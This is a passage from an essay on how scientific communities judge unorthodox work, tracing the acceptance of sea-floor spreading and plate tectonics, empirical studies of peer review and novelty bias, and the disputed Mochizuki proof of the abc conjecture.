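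Morley also estimated how fast the sea floor was moving. A pair of stripes, one strong and one weak, was about 35 kilometres wide. He estimated that the magnetic field reversed about every half million years, so a pair took a million years to form and the floor was moving about 3.5 centimetres a year. He warned that the figure was rough, but it lies within the range of 3 to 10 centimetres a year that Oreskes gives for the plates.

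Morley sent the idea to *Nature* in February 1963, and two months later the journal replied that it had no room. He then sent it to the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, which took until late August to reject it. The editor enclosed a note in which an anonymous referee called the idea interesting but "most appropriate over martinis". Morley's earlier recollection, *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting* (1986), gives the phrase as "a cocktail party". The Geological Survey of Canada's *Seafloor Spreading* reports that both journals found the idea too speculative, but by Morley's account only the second said so.

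On 7 September *Nature* published the same explanation by Fred Vine, a Cambridge graduate student, and his supervisor Drummond Matthews. Geologists now call this explanation the Vine–Matthews–Morley hypothesis.

Morley blamed the second rejection on experts' vested interest in the outcome of the debate. He may have been right, but he never learned who the referee was, and by his own description he was combining three unproven theories: drift, sea-floor spreading and a reversing magnetic field. American specialists had disputed field reversal since 1953, arguing that some minerals reverse their own magnetism as they cool. When Morley presented his idea to about forty geologists and geophysicists in Quebec in June 1963, nobody asked a question. He later supposed that nobody there had read anything about sea-floor spreading or rock magnetism, which could explain their silence even if their standards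 were not obsolete.

The referee had good reason not to believe Morley's hypothesis in 1963. But publishing an idea just invites others to test it, so the referee only needed to think the hypothesis was worth pursuing, and apparently did find it interesting.

### Why symmetrical stripes were a test

The hypothesis led to a prediction that opponents could recognise as a test, because it followed from a few simple steps:

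1. New rock forms at the crest of a ridge and takes on the direction of the field as it cools.
2. The floor splits at the crest, and half of the new rock moves away on each side.
3. When the field reverses, it does so everywhere, so rock on both sides starts to record the new direction at the same time.
4. If both sides move at the same speed, each boundary between stripes will be the same distance from the crest on both sides.

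The stripes on one side of a ridge should therefore mirror those on the other. Their widths should also match the history of the magnetic field, because a boundary's distance from the crest is the speed of the floor multiplied by the time since the reversal that produced it. The calculation below uses modern dates for the last three long-lasting reversals.

| Age of reversal | Distance from crest at 2 cm a year | Distance from crest at 3.5 cm a year |
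|---|---|---|
| 0.78 million years | 16 km | 27 km |
| 2.6 million years | 52 km | 91 km |
| 3.6 million years | 72 km | 126 km |

A faster-spreading ridge has wider magnetic stripes in the same proportions. If the speed has been steady, scientists can calculate it from one stripe boundary, and they then have nothing left to adjust to make the other boundaries fit. They could also date the magnetic reversals without assuming that the sea floor moves, by measuring the ages and magnetism of lava flows on land, and could check the sequence against cores of deep-sea sediment.

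Walter Pitman of the Lamont Observatory examined several magnetic profiles that ships had recorded across the ridge between the Pacific and Antarctica. One, called Eltanin 19 after the ship and its voyage, was remarkably symmetrical. He presented it at a meeting of the American Geophysical Union in April 1966 and, according to the historian William Glen, overwhelmed the audience.

The agreement between Pitman's profile and the other two records is harder to dismiss than the profile alone, because a sceptic could have objected that he had picked the best of several. Henry Frankel, a philosopher and historian of the drift debate, argued that this agreement ended the dispute, because people who believed in fixed continents had no reason to expect three unrelated methods to give the same sequence of reversals.

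Pitman's colleague James Heirtzler reportedly said that the profile was "too perfect" and that electrical currents in the earth's mantle must have caused it. Neil Opdyke, who told the story, thought Heirtzler was trying to avoid accepting the Vine–Matthews hypothesis. If so, Heirtzler understood which theory the profile supported. By the end of 1966 he and Pitman had published a paper supporting sea-floor spreading.

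Both sides could read the profile in the same way, since it was a graph of magnetic strength against distance. A few geologists who believed that the earth was expanding could also explain the symmetry, because an expanding earth would form new seafloor at the ridges. The historian Homer LeGrand thought that their theory explained the stripes nearly as well, and that it lost partly because its supporters were few and inactive.

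### Earthquakes and plates

A second test came from earthquakes. Long fractures cut across the ocean ridges, and the ridge on one side of a fracture is often far out of line with the ridge on the other. Suppose a ridge runs north to south and the part north of a fracture lies farther west. The obvious explanation is that the northern side has slid west, so earthquakes there should show it still moving west.

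In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson pointed out that sea-floor spreading implies the opposite. Between the two pieces of ridge, the floor north of the fracture moves east, away from the northern piece, and the floor south of the fracture moves west. Beyond that stretch, both sides move in the same direction, so few earthquakes should occur there. Wilson called such a fracture a transform fault. In November 1966 Lynn Sykes, also at Lamont, reported that earthquake records matched Wilson's predictions.

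In 1967 McKenzie and Robert Parker described the earth's surface as a set of rigid plates. An eighteenth-century theorem by Leonhard Euler implies that any movement of a rigid plate over a sphere is a rotation about an axis through the sphere's centre. Each point on the plate moves at a speed proportional to the sine of its angle from the axis, so a point 30 degrees from the axis moves half as fast as one 90 degrees away. Geologists could now measure a plate's movement in a few places and calculate it for the rest of the plate.

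The geophysicist Tanya Atwater used this geometry with Bill Menard to predict that new fractures would appear where a plate changed direction. They had no well-documented case when they published. When a new survey found the predicted pattern, she changed, in her words quoted by Ruse, "from a person playing a game to a believer".

### When opinion changed

According to the geologist and historian Ursula Marvin, most American geologists believed in fixed continents until the winter of 1966, and by the spring of 1967 the reaction against that belief was well under way. In a report of 29 April 1967, reprinted in Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*, some geologists called the evidence "formidable", while others thought it did not yet amount to proof.

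The sociologist John Stewart statistically analysed geologists' published opinions up to the 1950s, so his study cannot show when opinion reversed. He found that scientists who had published more before giving an opinion on drift were more hostile to it, while those who knew southern rocks or had trained outside the earth sciences were more favourable. Stewart suggested that experienced geologists had more invested in the orthodox view. They may also have known more of the objections, and Stewart admitted that his figures allow different interpretations.

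Many opponents changed their minds within a few years. James Gilluly, whose textbook had rejected drift in its early editions, later wrote that plate tectonics was "about as well demonstrated as anything ever is in geology". Stephen Jay Gould recalled in *The Validation of Continental Drift* that most students at his college had dismissed a visiting supporter of drift as "just this side of sane". Ruse retells another of Gould's stories, in which a Columbia professor who had once encouraged an audience to sneer at drift spent the last two years of his life promoting it.

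### Was it a Kuhnian revolution?

Many of the geologists involved thought they had lived through one of Kuhn's revolutions. Wilson and the geophysicist Allan Cox used his language, as did Marvin and Anthony Hallam in their histories. But *Philosophical Interpretations* points out that none of the four mentioned incommensurability.

Ruse agreed with them about the sociology and the psychology. Scientists had treated drift with contempt, several of the leaders were young, and Atwater described her first understanding of the plates as "an explosion inside". But he disagreed about method. In his view, geologists before and after the revolution valued hypotheses that explain many different kinds of fact, and tried to explain the past by causes of the kind and strength that operate today. He also thought the facts had kept their meaning, since an earthquake was still an earthquake. The difference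 was that geologists now had a great many new facts, most of them from the ocean floor.

Frankel (1981), in *The Non-Kuhnian Nature of the Recent Revolution in the Earth Sciences*, also denied that the revolution was Kuhnian, but for different reasons. He thought Ruse had understated the break, since opponents of drift dismissed the matching coastlines as an accident while supporters treated them as evidence. He objected that Kuhn describes either a field with no paradigm or the replacement of one paradigm by another, whereas geologists had three rival research programmes at once, based on contraction, permanent continents and drift. Critics called this division somewhat arbitrary, and Dana had indeed believed in both a shrinking earth and permanent continents.

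The philosopher and historian Rachel Laudan largely agreed with Frankel in *The Recent Revolution in Geology and Kuhn's Theory of Scientific Change* (1981). But she defended Kuhn against David Kitts, who had argued that geology had no revolution because its underlying physics stayed the same. She replied that Kuhn was willing to count Darwin's theory as a revolution, even though it didn't change physics or chemistry.

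The evidence favours Ruse on the most general standards. Whether more specific standards changed depends on how one states them. Uniformitarianism in Ruse's sense survived, but Schuchert's version, in which the large-scale arrangement of the continents stays much the same, did not. Americans had also distrusted Wegener for explaining so much with one idea, but in 1968 the seismologists Bryan Isacks, Jack Oliver and Sykes recommended plate tectonics because it brought many fields together under "a single unifying concept". Ruse is right that geologists such as Darwin had always admired this quality, so the Americans may have given it more weight than before without adopting a new standard. By then, plate tectonics had also passed tests that Wegener's idea had not.

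The kind of evidence that geologists relied on changed more clearly. In a 1988 article Oreskes called this an "evidential split". In the 1920s geologists argued about whether rocks, fossils and coastlines looked alike, a judgment that depends on the observer's experience. In the 1960s they argued about measurements of magnetism and earthquakes, and supporters brought back Wegener's evidence only afterwards. This helps explain why people who had never seen a South African glacial deposit could now agree.

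### A theory without an agreed cause

Gilluly said he was convinced, but added that nobody had yet proposed a model of what moves the plates that anyone else would accept. Geologists had pressed Wegener hard on this point in the 1920s.

Rachel Laudan argued that the missing mechanism had never been decisive by itself. Wegener's problem was that any conceivable mechanism for drift seemed to conflict with the view that the earth's interior is solid. Isostasy conflicted with that view too, but geologists accepted isostasy because the evidence was overwhelming. She concluded that they could have accepted drift without a known cause if the evidence had been strong enough, as they did in the 1960s.

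Hess had already answered the objection that continents cannot plough through rock. The evidence outweighed the remaining objection, that there was no agreed account of the driving force. Geologists kept looking for the cause of plate motion, unlike eighteenth-century physicists, who had stopped asking what causes gravity.

### Agreement by dominance

Laudan and Laudan (1989), in *Dominance and the Disunity of Method*, used this history to answer a problem that Kuhn had left open: how one account could explain why scientists disagree, why some of them develop new theories, and why they eventually agree. They proposed that scientists hold different standards. A new theory first attracts the few whose standards it meets, and their work improves it. Everyone agrees once the theory is dominant, meaning that it is better than its rivals by every standard held in the field.

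According to the Laudans, geologists held different standards, and the strictest was that a theory must successfully predict something new. The rocks of the southern continents satisfied du Toit, and polar wander curves satisfied Runcorn. The strictest geologists waited until Pitman and Sykes had confirmed the predictions about magnetic stripes and earthquakes. On this account nobody had to abandon their standards, and neither the long disagreement nor the sudden consensus was irrational. *Alfred Wegeners theorie van continentendrift en haar rivalen* (2021) also uses Larry Laudan's concepts to argue that both were rational.

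The argument is strongest if the standards differ only in strictness, because a theory that passes the strictest test then passes the rest. It is weaker if scientists want different things from a theory, as Kuhn thought. A geologist who cared above all about having a known cause had no reason to prefer plate tectonics in 1967, since a theory of fixed continents did not need a force to move them. Opponents in the 1970s also raised difficult cases that, in Marvin's view, supporters had partly ignored. Plate tectonics was far ahead by most standards, but probably not by all.

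The philosopher of science Matthias Kaiser replied in *Philosophers Adrift?* (1993) that the history does not support the Laudans' model and seems to weaken it. He argued that geologists could share the same methods and still disagree, because their theories affected how they read the evidence. The older evidence depended heavily on the observer, geologists needed better theories to make sense of the new measurements, and specialists found it hard to follow one another's results. Much more precise evidence could therefore bring geologists to agree even if their standards had never differed.

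Runcorn's case fits both accounts, since he may have had a lower standard than other geologists or a better understanding of rock magnetism. The silent audience in Quebec fits Kaiser's account better, because people who do not know what a result means cannot apply any standard to it. The Laudans are more convincing about the speed of the change in 1966, when predictions that anyone could check came out right. But another philosopher, Richard Nunan, argued that some of the evidence from the 1950s was novel by a reasonable definition, and it had not been enough to change most geologists' minds.

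Miriam Solomon, another philosopher, suggested instead that biases helped geologists agree. Geologists gave extra weight to their own findings and followed influential colleagues, and she thought that agreement would have taken much longer if they had all been completely rational. She proposed that a consensus is proper when the winning theory has all of the field's empirical successes. *The Devil is in the (historical) details* objects that arguably no theory, including plate tectonics, has ever met her standard. The same objection applies to dominance if "every standard" is taken literally.

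### The cost of waiting

A community that waits for dominance is unlikely to accept a false theory, but it may take a long time to accept a true one. Fifty-four years passed between Wegener's lecture in January 1912 and Pitman's in April 1966. Frankel calls it a sixty-year debate in *The Continental Drift Controversy*.

High standards explain only part of the delay. If geologists had been satisfied by the magnetic evidence from Europe and North America, they could have accepted drift in the late 1950s, about ten years earlier than most did. During the four decades before that, the evidence that later proved decisive did not exist. McKenzie thought its absence explained the date of the revolution, because plates are rigid and the ocean floor shows their rigidity far more clearly than the continents do.

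Geologists might have found the evidence sooner if more of them had thought drift worth pursuing. Around 1960, for example, Wilson was working on contraction, expansion and convection currents at the same time, much as Chamberlin had recommended, and his work on convection led him to the basic idea of plate tectonics. He had not believed in drift when he supervised Morley's research in about 1950.

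The magnetometer used to map the stripes was developed for reasons unrelated to the debate. Researchers at Gulf Oil built a version that could be towed behind an aircraft shortly before the Second World War, and the US Navy used it to hunt submarines. Mason and Raff later adapted it to tow behind a ship and published their map in August 1961. A plausible explanation of the stripes first appeared in print just over two years later.

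## How often do experts reject correct work because it breaks with their framework?

Geologists spent decades rejecting Wegener's theory of continental drift, which was right that continents move. Similar cases are easy to find. *Science advances one funeral at a time*, a post on an internet forum, lists eight scientists, including Wegener, whose colleagues dismissed ideas that later won acceptance. The post uses them as evidence that people trained in one paradigm tend to reject the next.

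A list of correct ideas that experts first rejected shows that such rejections happen, but not how often. Its compilers start from ideas that succeeded and look back for the opposition, so they leave out the wrong ideas that experts were right to reject.

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays. Many of his compatriots reported seeing its effects, such as a slight brightening of a faintly glowing screen. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed a prism that the experiment depended on. The observers kept reporting the same results. In the 1960s Soviet chemists described a dense, syrupy form of water, later nicknamed polywater, which formed in very thin glass tubes. Chemists published hundreds of papers about it before they established in the early 1970s that impurities explained its strange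 properties.

Either claim would have overturned accepted science if true, and both had able supporters. Similarly, a mathematician who commented on the forum post wrote that most of the exciting claims they had seen sceptical experts dismiss, such as faster-than-light neutrinos and a room-temperature superconductor, had turned out to be false.

Another contributor to the discussion noted that the lists also omit correct ideas that nobody ever revived. Counting them would make the experts look worse, but nobody knows how many there are.

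### Two kinds of error

A judge can reject correct work (false rejection) or accept wrong work (false acceptance). The number of each depends on the work the judge receives, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that a panel of experts judges 1,000 claims that break with the accepted framework, and only 20 of them are correct. If the panel accepts half of the correct claims and 2 per cent of the rest, it accepts about 30 claims, 10 of them correct, and rejects the other 10 correct ones. If 500 of the claims were correct and the panel accepted the same proportions, it would reject 250 correct claims.

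| | 20 of 1,000 correct | 500 of 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims accepted | 10 | 250 |
| Correct claims rejected | 10 | 250 |
| Wrong claims accepted | about 20 | 10 |
| Wrong claims rejected | about 960 | 490 |

The panel rejects half of all correct claims whether 20 or 500 are correct, and that rate is what matters to somebody with a correct theory to publish. A bystander who hears of a rejection and wonders whether the experts were wrong needs to know what share of the panel's rejections are mistakes. That share is about 1 per cent if 20 claims are correct and about a third if 500 are.

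A historian can't tell how often experts reject correct work just by counting the outsiders who were later vindicated. The count would be ten if experts had rejected half of 20 correct claims, but also if they had rejected only 2 per cent of 500.

The panel could reject fewer correct claims by being more lenient. Suppose it accepted 90 per cent of the correct claims and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. If 20 claims were correct, it would accept eight more of them, but it would also accept 196 wrong ones in total, and fewer than one in ten of the claims it accepted would be correct. If 500 were correct, it would accept 200 more of them and only 90 more wrong ones. So the right degree of strictness depends on how many unorthodox claims are correct, which nobody knows.

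To measure false rejection in real science, researchers need a set of claims that includes the forgotten ones, and a way to tell which were correct that does not depend on the experts who judged them. Journals and funding agencies keep records of what they turned down, which helps with the forgotten claims. To judge correctness, researchers have mostly had to settle for citation counts, the number of times later papers refer to a piece of work.

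### Planck's remark

The physicist Max Planck made the best-known claim about experts and new ideas. He wrote in his *Scientific Autobiography* that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die, "and a new generation grows up that is familiar with ...", rather than because they are convinced. He was recalling a dispute over thermodynamics in which he had failed to persuade Ostwald, among others. Ostwald later changed his mind about atoms and lived for more than twenty years afterwards, so the remark does not fit all of Planck's own opponents.

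If Planck was right, older scientists should be slower than younger ones to accept a new theory. In 1978 the philosopher of biology David Hull, with Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, tested this on Darwin's theory. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* appeared, to 1869, and age had no influence on whether the scientists accepted that species evolve. Other summaries call age a minor factor, so it is safer to say its effect was small. Hektoen International also mentions a study of plate tectonics in which older geologists accepted the theory earlier than younger ones.

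In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin cite Hull's study and two others, and conclude that each test has found little support for the idea that established scientists resist new paradigms.

These tests concern real changes of framework, so they are more relevant to Kuhn than most research on peer review. But like the lists of outsiders, they cannot detect a correct theory that older scientists suppressed, because researchers chose evolution and plate tectonics for having won. Age is also a poor measure of commitment to a framework, since a geologist who was 30 in 1960 had learned from the same textbooks as one who was 60.

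### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues tested the other half of Planck's remark, that fields change when their leaders die. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. Using software that groups papers by topic, they identified 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently published and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

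After a star scientist's death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, and people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more. Five years later, the outsiders' gain had made up for the collaborators' loss. Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central questions but used newer ideas and seldom built on the star's work. The outsiders' output of papers that became among the most cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, while their output of little-cited papers did not rise.

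Eminent scientists therefore seem to hold back new approaches while they are alive, but apparently not by rejecting them. Azoulay and colleagues found that fewer than 1 per cent of the stars they studied sat on the committees that review applications to the US National Institutes of Health. They concluded that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and papers that were never written for this reason do not count as wrongly rejected. There are signs of gatekeeping by the star's surviving allies, though. In subfields where more of the star's collaborators had recently sat on the funding committees, outsiders' output did not rise after the star's death, although these subfields were few and the estimate is imprecise.

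The effect came mostly from star scientists who died relatively young, and it was small for those who died at an advanced age. This does not fit the idea that old scientists cling to old paradigms. Azoulay and colleagues also say they were studying normal science, because biomedical researchers have worked within one settled explanation of how genes carry information since about 1970.

### Reviewers and novel proposals

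Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, observed judges more directly by helping to run a grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on diseases of the hormone system. Each of 142 faculty members scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, for a total of 2,130 scores. The proposals were anonymous, and the reviewers did not know who else was reviewing.

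A librarian described each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. Twelve keywords make 66 pairs. Boudreau and colleagues defined a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published medical literature.

Scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals and fell for the most novel fifth. Boudreau and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the 689 scores for which they had full author information. On that line, after allowing for topic, length and the author's record, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, or about one standard deviation of all the scores (2.6).

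Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a gap of about one point between the nearest and the most distant. This does not look like favouritism towards their own school. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists see more of a proposal's faults, and that all reviewers tend to misread ideas that do not fit what they already know.

The most novel proposals may really have been worse on average. A low score is a false rejection only if the research would have succeeded, and nobody observed whether it would have. Even if every score was fair, the result matters to researchers deciding what to propose, because they can expect lower scores if they stray too far from existing work.

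### What medical journals turned down

Researchers can sometimes trace what happened to papers that journals rejected. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62, and 757 of the others later appeared elsewhere. The accepted papers received more citations on average, but Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014) reports that the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers.

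The editors accepted only 62 of the 819 papers that reached print. If they had picked 62 at random, they would have accepted about one of the 14 most cited papers on average, and they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The editors seem to have been good at avoiding weak papers and perhaps no better than chance at finding the most cited ones. These results do not show that they were hostile to those papers.

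Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, objected that peer review was not at fault, because editors had rejected 12 of the 14 papers without sending them to reviewers. Fiona Godlee, who edited the *BMJ*, one of the three journals, added that such decisions were not necessarily mistakes, since an excellent biotechnology study may be of little use to doctors. Siler himself acknowledged that citations are an imperfect measure of quality. A survey by *Nature* had found that the most cited papers in science tend to describe widely used methods rather than change paradigms, so the 14 papers may not have broken with anyone's framework.

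The study still gives reason to be cautious about strict selection. *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), notes that methods that raise the average quality of published work may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding papers. Editors may also be inconsistent. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* reports that editors of the same journal who independently screened the same submissions agreed only modestly, differing mainly over loosely defined criteria such as novelty.

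Other studies that traced rejected papers found that journals usually choose well, judged by citations. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that a rejected manuscript later received, on average, about 40 per cent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published it. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports that articles in a journal of social simulation averaged 34.4 citations, while manuscripts it had rejected averaged 13.7 after other journals published them.

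Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a study of economics journals in which, among rejected papers, those with better reviews later received more citations. This partly answers the objection that papers in better journals attract more readers and therefore more citations, whatever their merit.

These averages are weak evidence of how reviewers judge unorthodox work. Nearly all submissions are normal science, so a reviewer who recognised good normal science but always rejected correct work from a new framework would still do well on them.

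### Do journals reject novelty?

In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) identified unusual work by looking for papers that cited pairs of journals no earlier paper had cited together. These papers were riskier, in that their citation counts varied more than those of other papers. They were less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years, and they tended to appear in journals with a lower standing than one would expect. They received significantly more citations from other fields than ordinary papers did, but not from their home fields.

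That last result could mean that specialists judged novel work by standards it did not fit, or that a paper that borrows from several fields is more useful outside its own. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied only published papers, so they could not tell whether good journals had rejected the novel ones or never received them.

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, had access to many of the rejected papers and reached the opposite conclusion. Two publishers gave them review files from the life-science journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and from 47 physics journals, and the final sample had 27,323 manuscripts. They calculated how rarely other authors had cited together each pair of journals in a paper's reference list. They then scored the paper's novelty by its most unusual pairs and its conventionality by its typical ones.

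The journals accepted 32 per cent of the manuscripts in the sample. Acceptance was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth, after adjusting for factors such as the number of authors and references. Conventionality made a larger difference, of 19.9 points. Papers therefore did best when they cited mostly familiar combinations of sources and a few unusual ones, although editors at *Cell* preferred less conventional papers when choosing what to send to reviewers.

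The preference for novelty came mostly from editors. In the combined data, reviewers' recommendations hardly depended on a paper's novelty, and reviewers disagreed no more about novel papers than about others. At *Cell*, when reviewers were equally enthusiastic, editors were 18.1 percentage points more likely to accept the most novel papers than the least novel ones.

Teplitskiy and colleagues had to take most reference lists from published versions, so they could not score the novelty of most unpublished papers. About half of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected are missing for this reason. The physics sample contains only 6,785 of 44,350 submissions, partly because of gaps in the database. Novel papers that every journal rejected would be missing from the data, and if there were many of them, including them would shrink or erase the advantage found for novel papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues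 think a severe distortion is unlikely, because novelty also predicted acceptance at *Cell* when they measured it from the original submissions.

Novel work may also face delays. Information Matters' *Higher novelty, longer handling process* (2022) summarises a study of about 700,000 publications in which Liang, Mao and Li found that journals took longer to handle more novel papers.

### Before and after the results

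Boudreau's reviewers marked down the most novel proposals, while Teplitskiy's editors favoured the most novel papers. The studies used different methods, but there is also a good reason why both findings could be right, which Teplitskiy and colleagues take from a mathematical model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom. In the model, reviewers are unbiased and value research that changes what people believe.

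Suppose reviewers think a surprising idea has a 10 per cent chance of being right. They may reasonably turn down a proposal to test it and fund something safer, because the work will probably come to nothing. If the researchers do the work anyway and their results raise the probability to 80 per cent, the paper has changed the reviewers' beliefs much more than one that raises a probability from 70 to 80 per cent. The same reviewers could therefore turn the idea down before the research and welcome it afterwards, without any prejudice against novelty.

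On this account, reviewers are most likely to reject correct unorthodox work before its supporters have strong results. Morley was in much the same position as a grant applicant, because he had an explanation of other people's measurements but no new measurements of his own. As a result, some correct ideas are never developed far enough to persuade anyone. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite evidence that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the proposals that funders reject.

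### New combinations and new frameworks

In the 2012 version of the grant study, "The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science", Boudreau and colleagues described novel projects as those that depart from existing research paradigms. But they measured novelty more narrowly, by new pairs of keywords. A proposal to treat a hormone disorder with a drug that doctors use for an unrelated illness might contain many new pairs, yet Kuhn would have called it normal science, because reviewers could judge it by their usual standards.

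Work that changes the framework can look unremarkable on novelty measures based on keywords or cited journals. Lavoisier and Priestley wrote about the same gases and metals, so their keywords would have been similar. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity had no reference list, so nobody could calculate its novelty from the journals it cited. Wegener would probably have scored highly, but for combining fossils, climates and gravity measurements rather than for denying that continents stay in place.

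If Kuhn was right that a new framework sorts things into new kinds, existing keywords may also fail to fit those kinds. The librarian in the grant study had to choose from the National Library of Medicine's fixed list of 26,579 terms. Azoulay and colleagues note that new terms enter this list only after a delay. If such a list had existed in Ptolemy's time, a librarian would have filed Copernicus's book under the old meaning of "planet".

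The evidence that journals welcome novel results does not carry over easily to new frameworks. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, results persuade sceptical reviewers because the reviewers can tell what the results mean. Reviewers can do this for a drug trial, and they could do it for Pitman's magnetic profile, which both sides could read in the same way. They may not be able to do it for results that make sense only to people who have learned the new concepts.

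Of the studies described here, only those of Darwin's theory and plate tectonics followed a change of framework, and they measured who accepted it sooner, not how many correct theories experts rejected. To measure how often that happens, researchers could give reviewers a mixture of correct and incorrect claims from unfamiliar frameworks and see which they rejected. The researchers would need to know which claims were correct, but by the time a science has settled that a new framework is correct, its reviewers have usually learned it.

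## Can a proof be judged by mathematicians who have not adopted its concepts?

Mathematics ought to be the easiest subject in which to judge work from an unfamiliar framework. Mathematicians do not have to wait for new evidence, as geologists did, or decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. A proof either establishes its conclusion or doesn't, and anyone who knows the rules should be able to check it line by line. This idea met a hard test in 2012, when Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers on his website in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, using a theory he had developed alone over many years.

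### The conjecture

The abc conjecture, from 1985, is about equations *a* + *b* = *c* between positive whole numbers with no common factor. The radical of such an equation is the product of the distinct primes that divide any of the three numbers. In 4 + 5 = 9 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so the radical is 30, well above 9. The radical is usually larger than *c*, but in 1 + 8 = 9 it is only 6, and in 1 + 80 = 81 it is 30.

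There are infinitely many such exceptions. The equation 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ is one for every *n*, because 9ⁿ − 1 is divisible by 8 and the radical counts the factor 2 only once. The conjecture is therefore that, for any fixed power above 1, *c* exceeds the radical raised to that power in only finitely many equations. The equation 1 + 80 = 81, whose radical is 30, is still an exception with the power 1.2, since 30 to the power 1.2 is about 59, but not with the power 1.3, which gives about 83.

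A proof of the abc conjecture would have large consequences. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem would follow in a few lines from an explicit version in which *c* is always smaller than the square of the radical. If *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ, the radical is at most *xyz*, which is less than *z*³, so *z*ⁿ would be less than *z*⁶ and *n* could be at most 5. Mathematicians had proved the theorem for exponents 3, 4 and 5 by the 1820s.

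### The disputed step

Mochizuki called his framework inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. His papers ran to about 600 pages, and other number theorists could not follow them. Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* describes pages of cryptic definitions followed by very short proofs, in which Mochizuki writes that the result follows from the definitions. He also refused to travel abroad to explain the theory. Mathematicians held workshops on it in 2015 and 2016 without reaching an understanding.

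In much simplified outline, the theory is meant to bound *h*, a measure of the size of *c*. If somebody could prove that *N* × *h* is at most *h* + *C*, where *N* is greater than 1 and *C* depends on the radical, then *h* could be at most *C*/(*N* − 1). With *N* = 5 and *C* = 40, for example, *h* could not exceed 10. But ordinary arithmetic gives no reason to compare *N* × *h* with *h* in this way. Mochizuki therefore works with two copies of arithmetic and a link under which a quantity of size *N* × *h* in one copy corresponds to a quantity of size *h* in the other. Theorem 3.11 of his third paper describes the first copy from the standpoint of the second, with some blurring that contributes to *C*. Corollary 3.12 then concludes that the inequality holds.

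In 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki. Scholze won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, that year. They concluded that the argument for Corollary 3.12 has a serious gap that nobody can repair. They argued that many of the theory's copies are unnecessary and can be treated as one object, but that doing so consistently brings back the factor *N*. The argument can absorb this factor only by allowing a blur as large as *N*. The inequality then becomes *N* × *h* ≤ *N* × *h* + *C*, which is true of every *h* and so puts no limit on *c*.

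Mochizuki replied that his critics had equated distinct objects, and that the gap came from their own simplification. Units of weight illustrate his complaint. One kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, and dropping the units gives the absurdity "1 = 2.2". The critics have an answer in the same terms. Keeping the units never shows that 1 is close to 2.2, and anyone who wants a conclusion about a single weight must eventually convert, which brings back the factor of 2.2. The dispute is about whether the theory contains something linking the two copies that makes comparing them informative.

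The dispute over Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture looks like Kuhn's problem of kinds, since the two sides disagree about when two things count as the same. Kuhn's remedy was for the judge to become bilingual, and Scholze and Stix made a serious attempt. But the two sides have not agreed on how to tell whether someone has learned the language. Mochizuki maintains that his critics do not understand the work. If understanding it required accepting Corollary 3.12, no rejection of the corollary could count against the proof.

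New concepts alone do not explain the impasse. Scholze's own theory of perfectoid spaces, published in 2012, also required number theorists to learn unfamiliar objects, and they were using it within a few years. Mochizuki and his critics agree that each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones, but they disagree about one step in particular.

### Publication without agreement

Kyoto University announced in April 2020 that the *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* had accepted Mochizuki's proof, and it appeared in 2021. Mochizuki is the journal's editor-in-chief, but its other editors said he had taken no part in the decision, according to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020). Masaki Kashiwara, who led the team that examined the papers, said their new notions had been hard to understand. The Japan Times' *Genius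 triumphs* quotes Scholze as saying his view was "unchanged".

The publication persuaded few people outside Mochizuki's circle. Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, takes a third position, that Mochizuki was right that many distinct versions of the same arithmetic exist but did not provide an adequate way to exhibit them. Joshi offers his own theory as a way to do so. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reported in August 2026 that most specialists still considered the conjecture open and that hardly any would discuss it publicly. Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician in Kyoto, is organising a year of international research for 2027 and 2028, partly to get people talking about the wider field without having to take sides on IUT.

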